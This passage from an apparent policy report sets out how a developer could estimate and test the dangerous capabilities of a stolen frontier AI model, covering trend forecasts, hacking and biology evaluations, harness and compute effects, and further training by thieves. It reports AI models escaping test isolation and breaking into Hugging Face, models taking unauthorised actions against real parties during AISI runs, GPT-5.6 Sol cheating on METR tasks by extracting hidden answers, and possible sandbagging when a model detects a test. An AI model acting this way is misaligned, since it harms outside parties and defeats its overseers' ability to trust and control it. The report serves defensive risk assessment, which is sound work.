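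Suppose that in late April 2026 someone had wanted to estimate the score of a leading model due in early September. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had just set a record of 161.7, on 23 April. The index's record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch's latest figures, and Epoch AI earlier put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024. There are 133 days between 23 April and 3 September, or 0.36 of a year, so the expected rise is 5.1 to 5.5 points and the forecast is about 167. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch's page on the model, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), gives its score as 167. (Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model: TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November.)

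This is one case, and the forecast was partly lucky. GPT-5.5 Pro was about 1.6 points above the trend line when it came out, and the forecast carried that surplus forward because it started from the model's score. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data gathered before Astra's launch, gives 165.3 for 3 September, with 90 per cent of new record-holders expected to score between 162.0 and 170.8.

The trend combines all developers, and a forecast for one company can be less accurate. OpenAI released another leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July. Starting from GPT-5.5 Pro, the same method would have predicted a score of almost 165, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. A forecast for Astra that started from GPT-5.6 Sol would have been about 163, nearly four points too low. At 14 points a year, that error equals about three months of industry-wide progress.

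The choice of predecessor explains part of the error for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, three points below the Pro version, and a forecast from that score comes within about half a point of GPT-5.6 Sol's result. A developer should therefore compare the stolen model with the predecessor that most resembles it. Epoch also fits the line only to models that set a record when they came out, 13 so far. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't set one, and a developer can't assume that an untested model would.

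A change in training methods can make even a well-established trend useless. The record score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models reaches 134 in mid-December 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. o1 scored 142.7, which put it more than a year ahead of that trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that several curves fit the progress since then about equally well, so it could not give a precise growth rate. If the developer trained the stolen model with a new method, it should raise the upper end of its estimate. Outsiders probably won't know to make this adjustment.

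The scores are also less exact than they look. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Epoch scored it at 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. By 1 September, Epoch's table listed it at 161.6. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes another general index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the company at first found Astra's performance similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. After revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points ahead.

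Governments should check which index a developer used for a reported score. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, with many private benchmarks added. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an outside writer's notes on the institute.

### Skills that ran ahead of the trend

Trends in individual skills have been less reliable than the general index, including in hacking, which matters a great deal after a theft. AISI estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete on its own with an 80 per cent success rate, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes.

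In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the length would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and just over an hour and a half at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that AISI thought would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt.

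AISI checked whether its February estimate depended too heavily on any one model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A trend can pass this check and still fail to predict the next model's performance, because the check uses only existing models.

The new models also did so well that AISI could no longer measure them properly. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and its tests limit how much text a model can process, which understates what the best models can do. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A developer relying on the February trend would have underestimated what a thief could do with either model.

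Scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose even more sharply, though it tests a harmless skill. Models play unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The best score was 0.5 per cent at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The table lists these scores beside the general index.

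| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch's trend line for that date | Score on Epoch's index | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 157.1 | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 163.1 | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 163.7 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 165.3 | 167 | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out 15 days apart and differ by half a point on the general index, well within the margin of error. Yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the general scores, even knowing them exactly.

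The benchmark's creators attribute Opus 5's improvement to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, since the format was public by then. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games, which is consistent with such training but doesn't prove it. Outsiders have to guess what a model was trained to do, but its developer can check the training records.

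For the same reason, a developer should pay particular attention to skills that a computer can mark automatically. Epoch found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it studied, and these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer and reward the model for it. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with few attempts and no outside tools. A program can often check whether a hacking attack worked, whereas checking much laboratory work in biology may require someone to carry out an experiment. The allowance for an unexpected jump should therefore probably be larger for hacking than for laboratory biology.

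### What a first estimate can support

A developer can reasonably give a range for the model's general ability, and should express it by comparison with models people already know. Suppose thieves had taken an untested model in early September 2026, and the developer had good reason to expect it to set a new record. Epoch's interval of 162 to 171 would be a sensible starting point. At the lower end, the thieves would have a model about as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been available since April. At the upper end, the model would be nearly five months ahead of the trend. The developer could narrow the range with benchmark results from late checkpoints, or widen it if the training method was new.

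The same range is weak evidence of whether the model has crossed a particular threshold. Someone who had predicted Astra's score of 167 exactly would still not have known that OpenAI would place the model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. AISI likewise cautions that its trend does not show when AI will reach a given threshold, or how well models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

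Evidence about the skill itself is more useful here, even if there is little of it. Suppose the predecessor could find flaws in test software but never built a working attack, an earlier checkpoint of the stolen model built one in 2 of 10 attempts, and engineers then spent a month training the model on similar tasks. The developer should tell its government that the finished model can probably build such attacks, but that it doesn't yet know how reliably or against what defences. If the checkpoint had failed all 10 attempts, the developer should report the failures and the test date, but should not conclude that the finished model is below the threshold. In either case, this should be one of the first skills the developer tests on the retained copy.

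## Testing the copy the developer still has

Training records show the developer which skills to worry about, and it can then measure those skills on the copy it still holds. In an emergency evaluation, it runs most of its planned pre-release tests, but in a different order, because managers and governments need some answer within a day or two. Testers begin with tests that take only hours and run longer ones in parallel. They skip the usual checks on safeguards because a thief can remove the safeguards.

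### Preparing the copy

Engineers first make a read-only copy of the checkpoint that investigators matched to the theft and record its hash. They run every test from that copy so that testers don't accidentally switch to a newer version if training continues. The copy should be on machines that the intruder never reached. Otherwise, the intruder might read the test results or steal a version that testers have modified to stop refusing requests.

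Testers can switch off filters and account controls, but removing refusal training takes more work. For some tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers requests that the ordinary version would refuse. A developer without one must make it through further training, as a thief would.

Until the helpful-only version is ready, testers can use the ordinary model and correct its scores for refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, shows how large the correction can be. One test in the report has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 per cent, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But Astra had refused many of the questions or deliberately left its answers incomplete. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose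 to 90 per cent, which is above the warning level.

The corrected score is an upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the calculation instead. That method would give a score of about 86 per cent for the same answers.

A helpful-only version sometimes does worse than the ordinary one. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. On another biology test, the helpful-only version did slightly better, scoring 0.45 against 0.42. If there is time, testers should run both versions and use the higher score, because a thief can use whichever works better.

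### Quick automated tests

Automated tests come next because software can mark the answers and run many attempts at once. The models also work fast. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds over a reverse engineering task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. With enough computing power, a developer could probably have its first hacking scores within a day and compare them with the previous model's.

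This comparison can't measure the full gap between two models when the tests are too easy. OpenAI gave two models four attempts at each of 262 reverse-engineering problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent and Astra solved 99.2 per cent. Astra is clearly better, but it solved almost every problem, so the test can't show by how much.

A model can also score well partly from memory. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, but on one problem it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI concluded that the scores might be inflated, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these,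 and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

For a stolen model, the set of recent flaws is much more useful. A thief can already look up old flaws, and the owners of the affected software have usually published fixes. The developer needs to know whether the model can attack software it has never read about. The developer probably can't build a good set of recent flaws quickly, so it should keep one up to date before any theft happens.

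Low scores can mislead too, especially if testers give the model only one attempt at each task. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing an attack. It will probably fail a single attempt, and the testers may record the attack as beyond the model. In ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 89 per cent of the time. A thief can keep trying for months, so testers should repeat any task on which the model comes close. AISI has published a free tool for dividing up limited computing power, which continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

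Individual puzzles don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Testers can check that with simulated networks like AISI's, which take longer than puzzles but also don't need a human to mark them. AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that completes one may still fail against a bank with a good security team.

### Expert-led tests and the 25 days of GPT-6 Astra

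Experts have to supervise the longest tests, because someone who understands the software must check any successful attack on it. OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system, and to turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. The tests ran in a laboratory setting, with up to 64 copies of the model assisting the main one.

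Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. The testers would have recorded a failure on the browser if they had stopped after a day, and would have overstated what Astra had done by then if they had reported the 29-hour success without checking it.

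Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which requires attacks on hardened systems. Differences in the targets, the time allowed or the software around the model may explain why Irregular's results differed from OpenAI's. A developer that had commissioned only the outside tests might not have reached OpenAI's conclusion.

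OpenAI assigned the Critical level 25 days after first announcing that it could not rule the level out. It made that announcement on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having made the decision the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary". The company assigned the level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

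OpenAI needed 25 days to get from a serious suspicion to a firm classification of Astra, and testing had begun before that. It took this long even though nobody had stolen the model and OpenAI had it on its own machines, knew which version it was testing and employed the people who had built it. The attacks account for little of this time, since the longest took 41 hours. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown, but the rest presumably went on preparing targets, checking results and internal review. The company was also strengthening its safeguards during these weeks, which would have occupied some of the same people.

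A developer under pressure from a theft might test faster by assigning more staff. It might just as easily be slower, because its security team would be busy with the break-in and it might not know which checkpoint to test. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but a government should expect to hear "we cannot rule it out" within days and wait weeks for a firm answer. A firm finding that the model lacks the ability would probably take longer still. Experts can confirm that an attack works by running it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model would also fail with more time.

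On 7 August, before the classification was final, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began adding stronger protection and encryption to the weights.

### Biology and autonomous research

Developers can test a model's knowledge of biology almost as quickly as its hacking ability. OpenAI's question sets mostly measure troubleshooting. The model reads about a laboratory procedure that went wrong and has to work out why. For one set, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and introduced realistic mistakes to make 156 questions whose answers the model could not find online. Twelve experts with doctorates took the same test, and OpenAI set its warning level at 36.4 per cent, the score of a strong performer among them. Astra scored 48 per cent, or 63 per cent after correction for refusals.

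These sets test whether a model could help novices make a known threat. OpenAI has other tests for the more serious possibility that a model could help an expert design a new one. In these, the model must predict the results of scientists' unpublished experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. A developer can run such tests quickly because the laboratory work is already complete. Deciding what score should cause alarm is difficult. OpenAI set provisional levels with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored below these levels on all four tests.

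Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four troubleshooting tests, and OpenAI treated it as High for biology as a precaution. The company said that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. A person with a correct answer on a screen may still contaminate the cells, order the wrong materials or fail to notice that something has gone wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in. About half could use the internet but no AI models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters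 that normally block dangerous answers.

Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and the group generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

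The result is reassuring about mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training in how to use them, but much less so about a model stolen now or a thief with trained biologists. The trial also had less statistical power than planned, because so few people in either group finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

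No developer could repeat this trial in time to help with the first decisions after a theft. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. AI companies released two newer models during the sessions, and the researchers added them partway through. A developer should still consider starting a laboratory study after a theft, because the thief will have the model for years. In the meantime, the developer has to rely on question sets, which may overstate how much the model would help a novice.

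Tests of autonomous research measure whether the model could speed up AI development. A rival state might value this ability more than hacking, since it could use the stolen model to improve its own. OpenAI tests its models on 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 per cent, which OpenAI considers below its High level for this skill. Most developers must have a similar supply of old bugs and could turn them into a test before they need it.

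In another test, OpenAI gives the model one powerful chip and five hours to improve a small open-weight model with data and methods of its own choosing. A developer with enough chips could run all 12 versions of this problem in an afternoon. But skill at improving a small model is weak evidence that the stolen model could design and manage the training of a leading one. Testing that directly would take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

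### An outside evaluation without a clear answer

A developer has reasons to play down what it has lost, so a government will want independent testers to check the results. The testers can use the model through the developer's servers without holding its weights. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, both in its final form and without the usual restrictions.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means human working time, as in AISI's hacking estimates. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can run. To estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, METR gave it more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure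 it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon three times, treating the cheating differently each time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
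| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. These measurements are imprecise even without much cheating. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

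Which row matters after a theft depends on what the thief wants. The first row better describes the model's usefulness to a thief who needs working software, since a program that only appears to work is of little use. For a thief who wants to break into computers, the cheating is a sign of ability, because some of it involved finding and exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Testers should therefore save the full record of every attempt along with the score.

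METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Other benchmark results shared by OpenAI, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. An assessor can sometimes tell whether a model meets a threshold without an exact measurement, if several kinds of weaker evidence agree.

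Outside testers depend on the developer for access, time and often permission to publish. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. AISI tested how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but did not have enough time to complete the part that involved longer tasks. A developer can also refuse access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A company that has just had a model stolen may have no contract with independent testers and may be reluctant to give more people access to the model. Agreeing terms and setting up secure access in advance would save days.

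### How much a result should change the estimate

Testers can interpret a result more clearly by calculating how far it should change their earlier estimate. To use invented figures, suppose the developer believes from its training records that there is a 30 per cent chance that the stolen model has a particular dangerous ability. The developer's test detects the ability 70 per cent of the time when it is present, and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when it is absent.

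Imagine 1,000 models in the same position. About 300 have the ability, and the test finds it in 210 of them and misses it in 90. Of the 700 that lack the ability, the test wrongly flags 35 and clears 665. The chance that a model has the ability, given each result, is then:

Positive result: 210 / (210 + 35) ≈ 86%

Negative result: 90 / (90 + 665) ≈ 12%

A positive result makes it almost certain that the thief has a dangerous model. A negative result cuts the risk by more than half but still leaves roughly a one in eight chance. A manager who heard only that the model had "passed" would probably assume a much smaller risk.

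These figures depend on how sensitive the test is and on the earlier estimate. If testers hurry and their test finds the ability only 40 per cent of the time when it is present, a negative result leaves a 21 per cent chance that the model has it. If the earlier estimate was instead 60 per cent, perhaps because the previous model nearly had the ability, a negative result from the original test leaves a 32 per cent chance.

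A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. Two negative results from independent tests of the same quality reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. But if both tests stop after a day and the model needs 29 hours, the second adds almost nothing. Testers gain more by changing the tools, the time limit or the team than by repeating the same test. They also need to allow for a model that detects it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, since it could do so in both tests.

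Positive results are easier to make more reliable. If experts examine each apparent success and throw out those that depend on memory or cheating, they might cut the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent. A positive result would then mean a 97 per cent chance that the model has the ability.

Developers rarely know how often their tests miss an ability. They can get a rough idea by running the same test, with the same time limit, on models already known to have the ability. If the test misses it in half of those models, a negative result on the developer's copy should not reassure anyone that the stolen model lacks it.

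### When testing causes a second incident

In an emergency, testers take a capable model, remove its safeguards and ask it to carry out attacks. OpenAI was testing models under similar conditions in July 2026 when the models broke into Hugging Face. This was not an emergency evaluation and the models had not been stolen, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several mistakes that a company in a hurry could easily repeat.

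The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI ran many copies of it on a hacking test, isolated from the internet and from each other, but the copies got around both restrictions. In late May, an internal team had already seen a model reach the internet without permission during training. After the models' activity caused an outage on 4 July, security staff closed the routes they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and allowed the tests to resume, but the people leading the response did not yet understand the extent of the problem. By 8 July, the models had found another way out, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

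Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for the test's answers, and that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the model "wasn’t trying to break things". Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the copies discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI had not switched on its usual monitoring for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

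The company made that estimate itself, with hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a separate analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The public depends largely on OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings.

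AISI had a similar problem later the same month, so the risk isn't limited to one company. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, a model used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that it had based its view of the risk of internet access on earlier models and had not updated it quickly enough.

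In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Rushed testers are more likely to make such mistakes. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains what happened, since the model sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. Still, checking that each task has a permitted solution is an easy precaution, and so is telling the model it may stop if it can't find one.

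After a theft, someone with the authority to stop the tests should also watch them as they run. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a model gets out of its test environment, testers should not restart the tests until they understand how it got out. The developer's managers may press for an early restart because they want results, but a second break-in would take investigators away from the theft and could harm another company.

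The developer can learn about the model's behaviour from safer tests. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July test and added decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that behaves well in one kind of test may not behave well in another, so the developer should run several kinds before describing a stolen model as well behaved.

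The most effective precaution is to run the tests without internet access, but this can make a model look weaker than it is, because it can't look things up or download a tool it needs. A thief's copy can do both. Testers can partly compensate by putting common tools and reference material in the test environment beforehand. They should also record the restriction next to the score, so nobody mistakes the result for the most a thief could achieve.

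## Why the thief may get more or less than the tests show

Suppose testers find that the retained copy completes a simulated break-in in 3 of 10 attempts. If checks confirm those successes, the score is a lower bound on what the stolen weights can do. The weights may well be able to do more, because the testers used one set of tools, cut off each attempt at a fixed limit and had perhaps a week. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR treats its own published time horizons as lower bounds.

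Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, more attempts or better tools. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score and what it could achieve with the best possible elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what the best elicitation would be, but researchers can compare weak and strong elicitation of the same model. Starace cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of a set of real programming problems with low-effort elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high-effort elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI evaluation, cites METR's 2024 finding that elicitation made a much bigger difference on some tasks than the choice of model version. Testers in a hurry will probably use whatever setup they have ready, so their first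 scores may be well below what a patient thief could achieve.

### The effect of the harness

The clearest measurement of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a different one on the same day.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so a fair comparison has to hold that setting constant.

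| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The adapter added about 36 points at the maximum setting and about 80 at the low setting. It also cut the cost of the maximum-setting test from about $26,000 to $17,000, so a thief would not need extra computing power to benefit from a harness like this.

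OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it recounts in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Puzzled by the model's low scores, staff read through its attempts and saw that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way.

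A thief could make both changes fairly easily. OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from outside users, but a thief who runs the weights has it on the same machine and can keep it. But the thief would first have to realise that this mattered, and OpenAI had to investigate to find the cause, even though it had trained the model itself.

The choice of harness affects some models much more than others. Starace ran five models with three harnesses on 139 questions that require skills such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the best harness beat the worst by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only about 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure leaves out attempts spoiled by a software defect, and counting those as failures halves it to 14 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions the most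 capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured one. A developer therefore can't use a correction measured on another model, and its testers have to try several harnesses on the retained copy.

### More computing power per task

A thief can also let the model work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured how much this helps. They gave models far more tokens per task than evaluators usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

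On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the token limit from 1 million to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, increasing it from 64,000 to 5 million raised scores by 11.9 points. The gains differed widely between models. On a set of programming tasks where evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the limit raised scores by only 0.3 points.

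Hacking was one of the skills that kept improving. AISI gave ten models 71 hacking puzzles and up to 50 million tokens for each attempt, and all ten were still gaining when they reached the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth with this formula:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

B is the largest number of tokens tested, and y is the percentage of tasks solved within a given number of tokens. The result, g, is how many percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. The researchers treat growth as weak when g is below 1.

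Suppose a stolen model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles within 25 million tokens each, and 46 per cent within 50 million. Then g is 6 divided by 0.301, or about 20, and the model would solve about 66 per cent within 500 million tokens. Most curves flatten eventually, so an assessor should treat this as a high estimate. The expense would not stop a determined thief. At the running cost RAND estimated in 2024, 500 million tokens would cost no more than $2,500. A newer and larger model might cost several times as much, but an intelligence service could still easily afford that for an important target.

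Newer models tend to achieve more with large token budgets, on both harder and easier tasks. If testers keep the token limit that suited the previous model, they may underestimate the new model by more than they underestimated the old one.

The thief may also get better feedback than the testers allowed. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. A hacker often learns at once whether an attempt worked, while someone growing a virus may wait days to find out.

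### Further training by the thief

With the weights, the thief can also train the model further. Two studies from 2025 give very different impressions of how much this and similar work can achieve.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an open-weight programming model's performance on hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. The model initially solved 58 per cent of them on average in a single attempt. The researchers limited themselves to eight hours on one powerful chip, costing less than $36, with no help from a stronger model or a human expert. The best method, which let the model revise its own instructions after each failure and try again, raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to at least 81 per cent. In a separate experiment, training the model on just 33 of its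 own successful attempts improved its performance on puzzles it had not seen.

Much of the gain depended on being able to try again. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when they allowed only one attempt. An attacker who wants to exploit a program can install it on a private machine and practise as often as necessary, but a login page that locks the account after a few failures allows very little practice.

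OpenAI's researchers gained less despite spending far more. Before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained away the model's refusals without damaging its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on 264 hacking challenges.

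The retrained model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one test, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Its hacking scores hardly changed. The improvement on the hardest challenges was within the margin of error, and no version got through the simulated networks without hints. Other techniques added at most four points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field.

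The gains were probably small because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively. Wallace and colleagues found that it mostly failed at hacking for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and its earlier training had already addressed those weaknesses. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had a reason to welcome small gains. But the researchers acknowledge that a better harness or better training data might have produced larger gains, and that their data included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

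An assessor can make a smaller allowance for further training if the thief took a fully post-trained version, because a raw checkpoint from the end of initial training has much more room for improvement. If time permits, the developer can train its retained copy as Wallace and colleagues did to estimate this improvement. The resulting model would be more dangerous than the stolen one, so the developer would have to guard it more closely.

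### Abilities that nobody tested

Testers can only score the abilities they thought to look for, and Bengio and colleagues point out that testers cannot anticipate every way people might use a model. Some abilities don't show up in scores and are found only when someone reads the record of what a model did. When ARC Prize looked through Astra's games, it found that the model had invented a compact algebraic notation for keeping track of them. With another harness that let it run code, Astra wrote small software libraries for individual games.

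A developer should have security specialists and biologists read a sample of the saved attempts, including failures. It should also list every dangerous ability it has not tested and mark each one as untested, because officials will probably assume that the model lacks any ability missing from the list.

### Models that recognise a test

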